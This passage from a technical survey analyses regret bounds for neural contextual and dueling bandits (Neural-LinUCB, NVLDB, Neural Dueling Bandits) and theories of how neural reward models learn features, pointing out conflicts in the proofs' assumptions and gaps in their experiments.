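The head θ* is the same in every round, and retraining does not change c because c is a fixed linear function of the gradients at W₀. Old feature vectors therefore satisfy the same equation as new ones. The error in the estimate of θ* comes from noise, which the usual confidence radius covers, and from ignoring c, which adds a bias of V⁻¹ Σ φ_s · c(x_s), where φ_s is the feature vector stored in round s. The proof bounds this bias and how much c can differ between two actions.

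It makes the following assumptions.

- Every input has length 1 and consists of two identical halves. One can arrange this by duplicating the input and rescaling it.
- The smallest eigenvalue of N is at least λ₀.
- At W₀, the gradients of the features for two inputs x and x′ differ by at most ℓ · ‖x − x′‖. This is the stability condition.
- The step size of gradient descent is extremely small.

With L for the number of hidden layers, and without constants and logarithms, the theorem then gives

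regret ≤ d√T + ℓ · L³ · d^(5/2) · E · T / m^(1/6).

Here E is the value of √(rᵀN⁻¹r) after subtracting the network's predictions from r. The first term is LinUCB's regret on known features. The second comes from approximating the network as linear. The approximation error is of order √m times the 4/3 power of the distance between the weights and W₀. That distance is of order 1/√m, so the error is of order m^(−1/6).

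If E and the other factors stay bounded, the second term falls to order √T once m reaches T³. For T = 1,000, that is a billion units per layer, ignoring constants, and the weight matrix between two such layers would have 10¹⁸ entries. But E can grow like √(TK) if the rewards have no pattern that the kernel can use, and the required width is then of order T⁶K³. The appendix also requires m to exceed a quantity containing H¹⁸, which is 10³⁶ when H is 100.

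### A conflict in the assumptions

Even an unlimited width does not rescue the bound, because ℓ has to grow with m. This follows from the paper's own formulas.

Xu and colleagues choose mirrored starting weights, so that the two identical halves of each input cancel and every feature vector is zero at first. In the first round, any difference in reward between two actions must then come from c. The stability condition limits the difference in c to about 2ℓE/√m, so if one action has a reward of 1 and another a reward of 0, ℓ must be at least about √m/(2E). The second term of the bound is then at least m^(1/3) · T/2, which increases with the width and is far above the largest possible regret, T. The proof also contains a term of ℓET/√m, which stays proportional to T at any width.

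The pseudocode has the same problem. If all features are zero, b and the head are zero from the first round on. The retraining loss multiplies the features by these zero heads, so it does not depend on W and the weights never change. All actions therefore tie in every round. With two actions worth 1 and 0 and ties broken at random, the regret is T/2.

A different starting point would let the network train, but ℓ would still grow with m. The gradients have length of order √m, and the smallest-eigenvalue assumption keeps the gradients of different inputs well apart, so their differences are also of order √m and ℓ cannot stay fixed. The theorem as stated does not establish √T regret.

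### What a lazy network cannot explain

Even if someone repaired the proof, it would apply only to networks that behave like a fixed linear model, with features that come from random starting weights. People use neural-linear models because they expect training to produce better features than these. In this analysis, moving the weights away from W₀ only adds error, so the bound gives no reason to train the hidden layers.

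With the settings of the Statlog experiment below and δ = 0.05, the theorem allows a step size of at most about 7 × 10⁻³⁵ times an unspecified constant. The proof then limits the change in the features to roughly 1/(T · n^(9/2)), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, regardless of the network's width. The tiny steps therefore keep the features almost unchanged, while the width makes the network nearly linear.

The best reply is that a proof gives only sufficient conditions, and the algorithm works well with networks of ordinary size. Xu and colleagues tested it on Statlog, Magic and Covertype for 15,000 rounds, averaging over ten runs. The network had two hidden layers, a width of 2,000 and a step size of 10⁻⁵. They compared it with LinUCB, with the neural-linear Thompson sampling of Riquelme and colleagues, and with NeuralUCB, which computes confidence widths from the gradients of all the weights. Neural-LinUCB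 had the lowest regret on all three data sets, and LinUCB had the highest.

It was also much faster than NeuralUCB.

| Data set | NeuralUCB | Neural-LinUCB |
|---|---|---|
| Statlog | 19,028 s | 783 s |
| Magic | 18,579 s | 7,263 s |
| Covertype | 11,941 s | 3,443 s |

A network of this size with nine inputs has about 36,000 hidden weights, so NeuralUCB's full matrix would have 1.3 billion entries, compared with 81 for Neural-LinUCB. The researchers therefore kept only the diagonal of NeuralUCB's matrix, which they suggest may have biased its exploration.

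These results are good evidence that stale statistics can be harmless in practice, since Neural-LinUCB did better than a method designed to recompute them. Nabati and colleagues likewise found that keeping old outer products does much less harm than discarding them. But the results do not support the theory, because the steps were about 10²⁹ times larger than the theorem allows (again ignoring the constant). Nabati and colleagues also saw the tangent kernel change during training at widths up to 1,024.

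The experiments also don't isolate the benefit of learning features. They don't include a network with random, untrained hidden layers, which might also have beaten LinUCB because its features are non-linear too. The exploration bonus was also small. Xu and colleagues set α to 0.02, while the theorem's formula gives about 8 for nine features, noise of scale ½ and a true head of length 1, so the learner may have been close to greedy.

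### Giving noisy observations less weight

*Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Bui, Mallada and Liu, 2024) improves the first term of the bound by changing how the learner fits the head. Ordinary ridge regression gives every observation equal weight. The paper's version divides each squared error, and each term of V and b, by σ_t², an upper bound on the variance of that round's noise. A floor of R²/d on σ_t², where R is the largest possible noise, limits the weight of any single observation.

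In practice the learner does not know σ_t², so it uses the upper bound (b − μ)(μ − a), where μ is the predicted reward and rewards lie between a and b. For a recommender that receives 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, the bound is 0.25 at a predicted click rate of 50% and about 0.02 at 2%. With R = 1 and 20 features, the floor of 0.05 replaces the 0.02, so an observation at 2% counts five times as much as one at 50%.

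If the learner knows the variance bounds, the first term falls from order Rd√T to order

R√(dT) + d√(Σ σ_t²).

With R = 1, d = 20, T = 10,000 and a variance of 0.05 in every round, this is about 890 instead of 2,000, before constants and logarithms. If the variance is always at its maximum of R², there is no improvement. The second term is the same as in Xu and colleagues' theorem, with the same stability condition and the same required width of T³, so the conflict over ℓ remains.

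Bui and colleagues tested the method on artificial rewards with 20 inputs, four actions and noise whose variance changed at random. When the reward was ten times the square of a linear function, the regret after 10,000 rounds was below 1,000, about 600 lower than for Neural-LinUCB and 1,200 lower than for NeuralUCB. The method also had the lowest regret on Statlog, Covertype and the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. It took the same time as Neural-LinUCB. In 100 rounds on MNIST, both took 0.43 seconds to choose actions, while NeuralUCB took 6.42.

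The weighting also reduced regret in a linear version without a network. The gain therefore seems to come from a better fit of the head, and it provides little evidence about how the features change.

### Proofs for networks that do learn features

Outside the lazy regime, a proof needs another justification for assuming that gradient descent finds good weights. *Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks* (Terekhov, 2025), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, uses pre-training for this. The learner starts with hidden layers trained on another task and has no head. The algorithm, Explore Twice then Commit, has three stages.

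1. The learner plays random actions and fits a head to the pre-trained features by ridge regression.
2. It plays more random actions and trains the head and the hidden layers together by stochastic gradient descent.
3. It stops learning and always plays the action with the highest predicted reward.

The proof assumes that the network can express the reward exactly and that the expected squared error is convex in some region around the best weights. Stage 1 is needed because a poor head could put the starting point outside this region. Small steps then keep gradient descent inside it with high probability. The ridge fit has an error of order ε₀²d that more data can't remove, where ε₀ measures how far the pre-trained features are from expressing the reward. So the pre-training has to be good enough that this error doesn't put the starting point outside the convex region.

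For contexts drawn independently from one distribution, the regret bound is then of order (KT)^(4/5), up to logarithms, as long as d is at most of order T^(2/5), with no condition on width. With four actions and a million rounds, this is about 190,000, or 0.19 per round, before constants. The bound grows faster than √T, but this analysis does show a benefit from training the features. If the learner skips stage 2 and keeps them frozen, the bound gains a term of ε₀√d · KT, which grows in proportion to T.

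The convexity assumption is restrictive. Suppose the correct prediction at x = 1 is 1 in the earlier one-feature network θ · w · x. The weights (2, ½) and (½, 2) both fit perfectly, but the point halfway between them, (1.25, 1.25), predicts 1.56. The same happens between any two perfect fits with positive weights, however close together, so the squared error is not convex in any region around a perfect fit. Terekhov points out that every ReLU network, the most common kind, has a similar symmetry, because multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive number and dividing those of the next by it can be done without changing its predictions. He also notes that local convexity generally fails when the perfect fits form a curved surface. He suggests that a weaker condition that allows such surfaces could replace convexity, but leaves this to future work.

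Exact regression also has a smaller role here than in Neural-LinUCB, because it provides the starting point for gradient descent, which then changes the head as well. GO-UCB, an earlier algorithm that Terekhov discusses, achieves √T regret outside the lazy regime but assumes an oracle that finds the global minimum for the whole network, an assumption neural-linear designs were meant to avoid.

Most other recent analyses stay in the lazy regime. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) expresses regret in terms of the network's gradients at its starting weights. *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2025) and *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) give bounds that depend on the effective dimension of the tangent kernel, roughly the number of directions in which the gradients vary substantially. Oh and colleagues'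 analysis of duels also uses the tangent kernel and has a bias term like the one in Xu and colleagues' proof. *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (2026) instead states its regret bound for features that are frozen from the first round.

Theorists understand feature learning better in single-index models, where the reward is an unknown function of the input's projection onto one unknown direction. *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits* (2026) cites a proof that one gradient step can recover this direction from a polynomial amount of data. A reward model has to learn many features at once. There seems to be no proof of √T regret for a learner that keeps training a network of ordinary width and refits its head exactly.

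## Dueling bandits with exact last-layer fitting

Neural-LinUCB needs numerical rewards because it fits its last layer by ridge regression. Oh and colleagues adapt the design to duels in an algorithm called Neural Variance-Aware Linear Dueling Bandits (NVLDB), which fits the last layer by logistic regression.

### One round of the algorithm

As in Neural-LinUCB, the head has d weights, where d is the dimension of the raw input, and the starting weights W₀ make every feature vector zero. Each round has up to five steps.

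1. The learner computes φ for each of the K actions with the current W and picks two actions by a rule that uses θ and V.
2. It observes which one wins.
3. After every H rounds, it takes n gradient steps on θ and W together. They aim to reduce the logistic loss over all past duels, with weight w_i on duel i, plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².
4. It then holds W fixed and minimises the same loss over θ alone.
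5. It adds w · v vᵀ to V, where v is the feature difference between the two actions, and never changes this term again.

In the simple version, every weight is 1. The variance-aware version sets w = 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the first action wins, and caps the weight when p is close to 0 or 1.

Step 4 is the convex oracle because W is fixed. Step 3 also changes W, so it isn't guaranteed to reach a minimum. Step 4 recomputes every feature difference with the current W, so it needs the raw inputs of all past duels, while V keeps the old differences.

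The penalty pulls θ towards a random vector θ₀ instead of zero. This fixes a problem in Neural-LinUCB's pseudocode, where an all-zero head keeps the hidden layers from ever training.

Oh and colleagues analyse three rules for picking the pair. Suppose actions A, B and C have estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5. The width of the feature difference is 0.7 between A and B, 0.7 between A and C, and 1.1 between B and C. The learner multiplies each width by 1.

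- **Asymmetric.** This is the greedy-plus-bonus rule. The learner picks A first and then B, whose estimate plus bonus is 1.3, against 1.2 for C and 1.0 for A itself.
- **Optimistic symmetric.** It picks the pair with the highest sum of both estimates and the width between them. This is again A and B, with 2.3.
- **Candidate-based symmetric.** It drops any action that trails a rival by more than the width between them, and then picks the remaining pair with the largest width. Here nothing drops out, so it picks B and C.

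If the estimates are right, dueling A and B gives an average regret of 0.2, and dueling B and C gives 0.45. The candidate rule accepts more regret for a more informative duel. Each rule also has a Thompson sampling version, and all six versions have the same regret bound up to logarithmic factors.

### Bounding the head in two passes

Oh and colleagues have no formula like the one for ridge regression, so they need two passes to show that the length of θ stays below a constant. The proof needs this bound because a longer θ magnifies the error from outdated features.

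The first pass uses only the fact that θ minimises the loss. A head of zero predicts ½ for every duel, which gives a loss of log 2 per duel when the weights are 1, and the minimiser's total loss cannot be higher than the zero head's. The penalty is part of the loss, so (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² is at most t · log 2 after t duels, plus a constant. With λ = 1, this bounds the distance from θ to θ₀ by about 37 after 1,000 duels and about 118 after 10,000.

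At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to θ is zero:

Σ w_i · (σ(θ · u_i) − y_i) · u_i + λ(θ − θ₀) = 0.

Here u_i is the feature difference in duel i under the current W, and y_i is 1 if the first action won and 0 otherwise. The confidence bound requires a similar equation with the stored differences v_i, because V contains those. Replacing u_i with v_i introduces a small error for each past duel. In a wide network, each feature vector drifts by at most order m^(−1/6), and the errors add up to order t/m^(1/6), even if θ is as long as the first bound allows. A width of order T⁶ keeps this total below a constant. The confidence bound then limits the length of θ to a constant.

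In the second pass, the constant replaces the earlier limit of order √t, and the total error falls to order √t/m^(1/6).

The second pass appears to have a gap. It treats the residuals y_i − σ(θ · u_i) as fresh noise with mean zero, but a residual has mean zero only if the fitted model predicts the true probability, and the learner has already fitted θ and W to the same labels. The √T regret does not depend on this step, because at a width of T⁶ the first pass already limits the error to a constant. The gap would matter for reducing the required width to T³, which Oh and colleagues leave for future work.

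### The part of the reward that the features miss

As in the proof for Neural-LinUCB, the true reward is θ* · φ(x; W) + c(x), where c is the part that the last-layer features miss. The logistic fit ignores c, which biases θ. In the proof the bias is U⁻¹M_t, where U is the Gram matrix with each term multiplied by a slope of σ, and

M_t = Σ w_i · [σ(θ · u_i) − σ(θ · u_i + c_i)] · v_i.

The bracket is the error in the predicted probability of duel i from leaving out c_i, the difference in c between the two actions. Oh and colleagues describe M_t as a discrepancy between features from different rounds, but by this formula M_t would be zero if c were zero, even if the features had drifted. The proof bounds the drift separately.

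They also write that the bias vanishes in wide networks, but their bound on U⁻¹M_t does not contain m. The feature gradients grow like √m while the weight change that defines c shrinks like 1/√m, so the two cancel. The effect of the bias on regret does shrink with width, because it depends on the feature difference between two actions, and the proof limits every such difference to order m^(−1/6). This is unwelcome, since it means that the features of a wider network distinguish less between actions.

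The assumptions conflict here as they did for Neural-LinUCB. To see why, suppose the learner skips step 3. W stays at W₀, every feature vector is zero, and all actions tie in every round. The proof uses only two facts about step 3, that W stays close to W₀ and that the loss ends no higher than it began, and both still hold. The theorem would therefore guarantee √T regret for a learner that chooses at random, which is possible only if all actions have almost the same reward. If the rewards differ, the stability constant ℓ again has to grow with m, and the guarantee is lost.

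### Regret bounds and the weighting of duels

Taken at face value, the theorems bound the average regret of the simple version by order d√T and that of the variance-aware version by order

√(dT) + d√S, where S = Σ p_t(1 − p_t)

is the total variance of the labels. Both bounds also contain a term of order d³ · E^(4/3) · T/m^(1/6) for the approximation error of the network, where E again measures how hard the rewards are to fit with the kernel.

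Linear methods that weight by variance can reach regret of order d when the labels are almost noiseless. Oh and colleagues explain that a neural learner cannot do this because it must also learn its features, and errors in the features accumulate. This accounts for the term with m. However, the √(dT) term would remain even with perfect features and S = 0, because capping the weights has the same effect as raising every label's variance to at least 1/d. This adds T/d to S, which contributes d · √(T/d) = √(dT) to the regret.

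Under the Bradley-Terry model, the variance-aware bound cannot be much better than the simple one. The theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1, so no action beats another with probability above 0.88, and every label has a variance between 0.105 and 0.25. With d = 5 and T = 10,000, the simple bound is 500 and the variance-aware bound is between 386 and 474, before constants. A larger reward range would allow labels with less noise, but the hidden constant contains κ, the reciprocal of the smallest slope of σ. The slope at a given reward difference equals the variance of the label, so if every duel has variance s, the second term of the variance-aware bound is of order d√(sT)/s = d√(T/s), which increases as the noise falls.

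The weighting also seems wrong for duels. With numerical rewards, a noisy observation contains less information, so it should count for less. In a duel, a close contest has the noisiest label, but its probability also responds most strongly to a change in the reward difference. The ordinary logistic loss already balances these two effects. Oh and colleagues note that their weights are proportional to the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how much a label reveals about the reward difference, so the least informative duels get the largest weights.

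Suppose there is one feature, the true head is 1, and the data contain n duels with a feature difference of 1 and n with a difference of 4. The ordinary fit has a large-sample variance of about 2.09/n. Dividing each loss by its label's variance, without a cap, raises this to 3.15/n, so the learner needs about 51% more duels for the same accuracy. Li and colleagues' one-pass method does the opposite and multiplies each term of the Gram matrix by the slope of σ.

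### Exploring with every weight in the network

Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) had already proved a regret bound for duels in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, without separating the head from the rest of the network. Their learner uses the asymmetric rule, but its Gram matrix contains the gradients of the network's output with respect to every weight. In the theory, it computes these gradients at the starting weights, so the coordinates stay fixed. The proof assumes that training ends where the loss gradient is exactly zero for all weights. NVLDB needs this only for θ, where a convex solver can achieve it.

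The methods also differ in how wide the network must be. The table follows the comparison by Oh and colleagues and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Learner | Feedback | Gram matrix covers | Required width | Width at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-LinUCB | numerical | last layer | T³ | 10⁹ |
| NeuralUCB | numerical | all weights | T⁷ | 10²¹ |
| NVLDB | duels | last layer | T⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
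| Verma and colleagues | duels | all weights | T¹⁴ | 10⁴² |

The figure of T⁶ assumes that E stays bounded. If E grows like √(TK) instead, the same argument requires T¹⁰K⁴.

The required width of T¹⁴ is higher than necessary because of an error in an exponent. Verma and colleagues show that training moves the weights by at most order √(t/m). The error of the linear approximation is √m times the 4/3 power of this distance, which is t^(2/3)/m^(1/6), but they print t^(4/3)/m^(1/6). The proof requires T times this error to stay below a constant. The printed exponent leads to a width of T¹⁴. The correct one leads to T¹⁰, which at T = 1,000 is 10³⁰, still far too wide to build.

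The regret bound of Verma and colleagues is of order κ · D · √T, where D is the effective dimension. They define D as log det(I + G/(κλ)), where G sums the outer products of gradient differences over all pairs of actions in all rounds. The bound is useful only if D grows more slowly than √T. But the proof also assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is at least λ₀, and for a very wide network this implies

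D ≥ T(K − 1) · log(1 + λ₀K/(κλ)).

With five actions, λ = 1, λ₀ = 0.1 and rewards between −1 and 1, D is at least 205 after 1,000 rounds, while √T is about 32. D can grow slowly only if λ₀ shrinks as more inputs arrive. NVLDB's bound replaces D with d, which is fixed, but E can still grow.

*Neural Logistic Bandits* improves the factor κ for a learner that chooses one action and receives a yes-or-no reward, such as a click. It makes the same assumptions about the kernel and the width, and also explores with the gradients of all weights at their starting values. Its main tool is a new inequality for the accumulated noise that depends on the weights only through the effective dimension. Earlier inequalities either contained the worst-case κ or grew with the number of weights.

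The first algorithm in the paper has regret of order D√(κT), which is smaller by a factor of √κ than the rate for Verma and colleagues' method on the same problem, or about 12 times smaller at κ = 150. The second algorithm weights each observation by its estimated slope, again the opposite of NVLDB's weighting, and has regret of order D√(T/κ*), where κ* is the reciprocal of the average slope at the best actions. This bound falls as κ* rises because the paper measures regret in lost probability of success. When the best action almost always succeeds, a small difference in reward hardly changes that probability.

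Neither algorithm in *Neural Logistic Bandits* uses exact regression, because gradient descent trains all the weights. The Gram matrix is much larger than NVLDB's, but the gradients can express the whole reward, so the analysis has no counterpart of c. For a network like the one in NVLDB's main experiments, with about 11,000 weights, the full Gram matrix has about 121 million entries, compared with 25 in NVLDB's.

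### What the experiments tested

Oh and colleagues ran their main experiments with five inputs, five actions and 20 random seeds. The true reward was cos(3Θ · x), 10(Θ · x)² or a quadratic form, with Θ drawn at random. They compared NVLDB with two linear dueling algorithms, CoLSTIM and the variance-aware VACDB, and with both algorithms of Verma and colleagues. The NVLDB variants had lower regret than all four on every problem. Their networks were 100 units wide, or 32 according to the appendix.

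The program omits the exact fit that the method's theory relies on. Oh and colleagues call it infeasible to find parameters that satisfy the zero-derivative condition exactly, so they trained θ and W together by gradient descent. But fitting θ alone exactly is easily feasible. With W fixed and five features, one Newton step on 1,000 duels takes roughly 25,000 multiplications.

They also reset V at the start of each round and say this adds little computation. This suggests that the program rebuilds V from stored duels with the current features, so V would always match those features. The width multiplier was 1. For the simple version at round 1,000, the theorem's formula gives about 3,900, assuming λ = 1, a true head of length 1 and a failure probability of 5%. With a multiplier that large, the estimated rewards would have almost no effect on the learner's choices.

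The comparison with the method of Verma and colleagues may be uneven. NVLDB took 20 gradient steps in every round, while Verma and colleagues describe 50 steps after every 20 rounds, an average of 2.5 per round. Oh and colleagues ran the official code unchanged. If that code uses the settings in Verma and colleagues' paper, NVLDB took eight times as many gradient steps, and the extra training could explain some of its advantage.

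Oh and colleagues also report that using only the last layer for exploration makes the method about 28 times faster than using the gradients of all weights. This speedup is plausible. It is smaller than the difference in matrix sizes would suggest, presumably because both methods still have to train a network.

On the Statlog data with noiseless labels, the variance-aware version of the optimistic rule had a regret of 0.017 at round 200, against 0.199 for the version with equal weights. But in this task the action with the higher number always wins, so the learner only has to find one ranking of seven actions that holds in every context. The variance weighting also changes the amount of exploration. Since p(1 − p) is at most ¼, every variance-aware weight is at least 4 unless the cap is lower. V then grows at least four times as fast, and the widths soon fall to half or less of what equal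 weights would give. A learner with equal weights and a smaller bonus might have done just as well.

NVLDB did much worse with more inputs. With 100 inputs, a width of 100 and the reward 10(Θ · x)², its regret after 10,000 rounds was 6.05 ± 0.74 per round. Oh and colleagues count this as evidence of robustness because the regret per round was still falling. But if this test also used five actions, choosing at random would give a regret of about 5.9 per round, which would mean NVLDB did no better than random choice. With five inputs and 500 units, its regret was 0.39 per round, compared with about 4.7 for random choice.

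## Learning features first, then freezing them and fitting the head

Training the features and the head on the same labels breaks the independence that confidence bounds require. The proofs for Neural-LinUCB and NVLDB deal with this by keeping the features almost constant. One can instead train the features freely, freeze them, and then fit the head to new labels. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses this scheme for a reward that depends on a single direction in the input. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, with features learned from many raters and a separate head for each new user.

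### A reward with one hidden direction

In the model that Higuchi and colleagues study, each input x consists of k independent standard Gaussian numbers. The true reward is

r(x) = g(z), where z = u · x.

Here u is an unknown unit vector and g is an unknown polynomial with an upper limit. The learner observes r(x) plus noise spread evenly between −c and c. Its network has N units,

r̂(x) = (1/N) · Σ_j θ_j · h(w_j · x + b_j),

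where each w_j is a unit vector, h is a polynomial, and θ is the head.

Stage one trains only the directions w_j by gradient descent, with no biases and the head fixed at random signs. It uses each sample for a single step. Stage two draws random biases b_j, freezes the features, and fits θ by weighted ridge regression.

Finding u is the hard part. Once enough of the w_j point along u, stage two is easy, because units with different biases compute different functions of z. For example, with h(z) = −z², any quadratic in z is a linear combination of the three parabolas given by biases of −1, 0 and 1.

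### Information and generative exponents

A random starting direction w has an overlap w · u of about 1/√k, or 0.01 when k = 10,000. How fast gradient descent raises the overlap depends on the Hermite polynomials, which begin

He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

The information exponent of g is the smallest i ≥ 1 for which the average of g(z) · He_i(z) is nonzero. The average push on w towards u is proportional to (w · u)^(i−1). When w · u is 0.01, this factor is 0.01 for i = 2 but one millionth for i = 4.

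The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent one can get by first applying a function to the reward. For example, g = −He₄ has no correlation with He₁, He₂ or He₃, so its information exponent is 4. But the average of g(z)² · He₂(z) is 192, so squaring the rewards lowers the exponent to 2. No function of the reward can lower it to 1, because g(z) = g(−z), so any function of g is also symmetric, and the average of z times a symmetric function is zero.

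Higuchi and colleagues get this reduction by giving each sample with label y a weight of e^(y/τ₁), where τ₁ is a temperature. The gradient then contains

y · e^(y/τ₁) = y + y²/τ₁ + …,

which includes the square. Let p be the generative exponent and I the smallest power of g whose information exponent is p. Their theorem says that, with high probability, a constant fraction of the units reach a substantial overlap with u after a number of samples of order

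τ₁^(2(I−1)) · k^max(p−1, 1),

up to logarithms. A further τ₁^(2(I−1)) · k/s² samples raise the overlap to 1 − s.

For polynomials, p is at most 2, because a high even power of g is largest far from zero, where He₂(z) = z² − 1 is positive, and so must correlate with He₂. The number of samples needed therefore grows in proportion to k. The table compares this with unweighted training.

| g(z) | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Samples, unweighted | Samples, weighted |
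|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − z² | 2 | 2 | k | k |
| −z⁴ + z³ + 6z² − 3z − 3 | 3 | 1 | k² | τ₁²k |
| −z⁴ + 6z² − 3 | 4 | 2 | k³ | τ₁²k |

With 1,000 inputs, learning the last reward takes on the order of a billion samples without weighting and 1,000 · τ₁² with exponential weighting, ignoring constant factors. Training on squared labels would also work here.

The theorem requires the temperature τ₁ to exceed a threshold that does not depend on k. Earlier analyses needed a temperature that grew with log k, which makes the weights nearly uniform and weakens the signal. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the threshold stops the learner from concentrating too early on a few misleading high-reward samples, but its role in the proof is to make the first useful term of the expansion larger than the rest. For −He₄ the first two terms are 192/τ₁ and −13,824/τ₁², so this argument needs τ₁ well above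 72. Numerical integration gives a signal of about 10 at τ₁ = 3, so much lower temperatures may work too.

### Why a small prediction error can give a bad policy

The learned reward r̂ is used to build a policy, so Higuchi and colleagues judge the fit by that policy's true average reward. Under the usual KL penalty, the policy weights the reference model's responses by e^(r̂/τ₂), where τ₂ is the temperature at deployment.

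Suppose 99.9% of the reference model's responses are ordinary, with a true reward of 0, and 0.1% are odd, with a true reward of −1. The fitted model is right about the ordinary responses but gives the odd ones a reward of 2. Its mean squared error on the reference model's responses is only 0.009.

| τ₂ | Share of odd responses | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | −0.007 |
| 0.3 | 44% | −0.44 |
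| 0.2 | 96% | −0.96 |

Higuchi and colleagues weight each sample in stage two by e^(y/τ₂) to make the regression more accurate on responses that the ideal policy would choose. This does not help in the example, because the odd responses have low labels. At τ₂ = 0.2 their weight falls by a factor of about 150 relative to the ordinary ones, and the weighted squared error drops to 0.00006, but the policy is as bad as before.

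The alternative Higuchi and colleagues analyse uses weights of e^(r₀(x)/τ₂), where r₀ is a surrogate reward fixed before the regression. If r₀ overrated the odd responses in the same way, they would get 22,000 times the weight of ordinary ones and the regression would correct the mistake. But in the version with a proof, r₀ is the network at the end of stage one, before its head is fitted to any labels. Higuchi and colleagues suggest dividing the samples into blocks and updating the surrogate after each block.

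Label weighting also gives more weight to samples with positive noise, so the fit overestimates every reward by c · coth(c/τ₂) − τ₂. This is harmless if the noise is the same everywhere, because adding a constant to all rewards leaves the policy unchanged. But if people disagree more about some responses, with c = 1 for these and c = 0.2 for the rest, then at τ₂ = 0.5 the fit overestimates the contested responses by about 0.5 relative to the others.

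### The bound on the policy's value

The proof follows a path of policies from the one built on the true reward r to the one built on r̂. Along this path, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between r and the error r̂ − r, divided by τ₂. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives a bound in terms of the weighted prediction error and a coverage factor D, which is large if policies on the path often choose responses that are rare in the weighted regression data.

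The theorem compares the learned policy with an ideal policy at a target temperature τ*. For label weighting and a g with an ordinary quadratic peak, the difference in average true reward is, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, at most of order

|τ* − τ₂| + τ₂ + M · D · [(1/N + s)/τ₂^1.75 + 1/(τ₂^1.375 · (nδ)^¼)].

Here n is the number of samples in stage two. The analysis restricts the inputs to a ball, and M is the largest absolute reward within it. The first two terms come from the choice of temperature and from the ball. In the bracket, 1/N + s accounts for features that cannot express the reward exactly, and the last term accounts for noise.

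At low temperatures, the ideal policy's average reward is about τ₂/2 below the maximum, so lowering τ₂ from 0.2 to 0.1 can raise the average reward by about 0.05. But this also multiplies the two terms in the bracket by 3.4 and 2.6, and returning the noise term to its previous size takes 45 times as many samples. How far a developer should lower τ₂ therefore depends on the features and the data.

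The two stages can use different temperatures because the features are frozen before stage two, so a lower τ₂ can no longer damage them. Stage one needs a τ₁ that gives a strong signal about u without relying on a handful of samples. With −He₄, an input with a reward of 6 gets 20 times the weight of one with a reward of −3 at τ₁ = 3, but 8,100 times at τ₁ = 1.

The bound is too loose for choosing τ₂ in practice. For −He₄ with 1,000 inputs and at least as many units, the ball's radius must be at least about √1,000, which makes M nearly a million, although the reward never exceeds 6. The coverage factor D depends on the fitted reward, so Higuchi and colleagues must assume a limit on it in advance. Surrogate weighting has a worse guarantee. If the directions w_j and u span 100 dimensions, halving τ₂ can multiply the approximation term by 2⁵¹.

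The bound also seems to understate the error from an inexact direction. If all the recovered units end up with the same w, where w · u = 1 − s, then for the reward 1 − z² the best function of w · x leaves a share 1 − (1 − s)⁴ of the variance unexplained. The typical error is 0.2 standard deviations at s = 0.01 and 0.02 at s = 0.0001. So unless the errors of different units cancel, the error shrinks like √s, which is slower than the rate of s in the theorem. Cancellation looks doubtful because all the units train on the same samples.

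### What the fresh samples achieve

Stage two freezes φ before drawing its samples, so the feature vectors can't depend on the new noise. The noise terms in the head's error then average to zero (with label weighting, after subtracting the constant shift), and the usual ridge regression analysis applies.

In the earlier example with 100 inputs whose true reward was 0, the head fitted to features that had memorised the noise had a weight of 0.99. If the head were fitted to 100 fresh labels with the same features, the weight would typically be about 0.1 from zero, as it would with features chosen in advance. The memorised features are still useless, but they no longer get a large weight.

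The drawback is that fitting the head uses none of the labels from stage one. This matters little when the head has only a few features to fit, but more when it has thousands of weights.

### Limits of the single-index analysis

Real prompts and responses are not Gaussian, and a useful reward surely depends on more than one direction. The paper contains no experiments. Developers also don't usually weight their training data by e^(y/τ₁), so the result describes a modified training method more than current practice.

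Extending the result to comparisons would take a different argument. Every function of a label that is either 0 or 1 is linear in that label, so weighting cannot lower the exponent. The sigmoid in the Bradley-Terry model may lower it instead, because the sigmoid is a non-linear function of the rewards. For −He₄, the average product of He₂ and the probability that an input beats a random opponent is about 0.18. Comparisons therefore contain a degree-2 signal even without weighting, although a full proof would need much more.

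### Shared features with a head for each user

Barreto and colleagues work with comparisons from the start. Most reward models treat all raters as one person, so if 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, the model sides with the majority for everyone. Barreto and colleagues instead give person h the reward

r_h(x) = θ_h · φ(x),

where everyone shares φ and each person has a separate head θ_h. They call this a reward-feature model, or RFM.

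Each training comparison comes with an anonymous rater number. Gradient descent minimises the logistic loss over φ and all the raters' heads together. For a new user, the developer freezes φ and fits only θ_h to that user's comparisons by ordinary logistic regression. In the main experiments, φ is Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google, with its final layer replaced by 32 outputs. Each user's head has 32 weights, while the shared part has about 2 billion.

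Two concurrent papers, PReF by Shenfeld and colleagues and LoRe by Bose and colleagues, propose nearly the same architecture. According to Barreto and colleagues, PReF adds a more stable way to start training and includes a small test with human users. LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, which slightly restricts the preferences it can express.

### Examples per rater and number of raters

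Barreto and colleagues ask how far a model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss over the whole population. Suppose m raters each label n comparisons, and the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

[G + √(G² + 18Gm · (V_within/n + V_between))] / (3m), where G = ln(2/δ).

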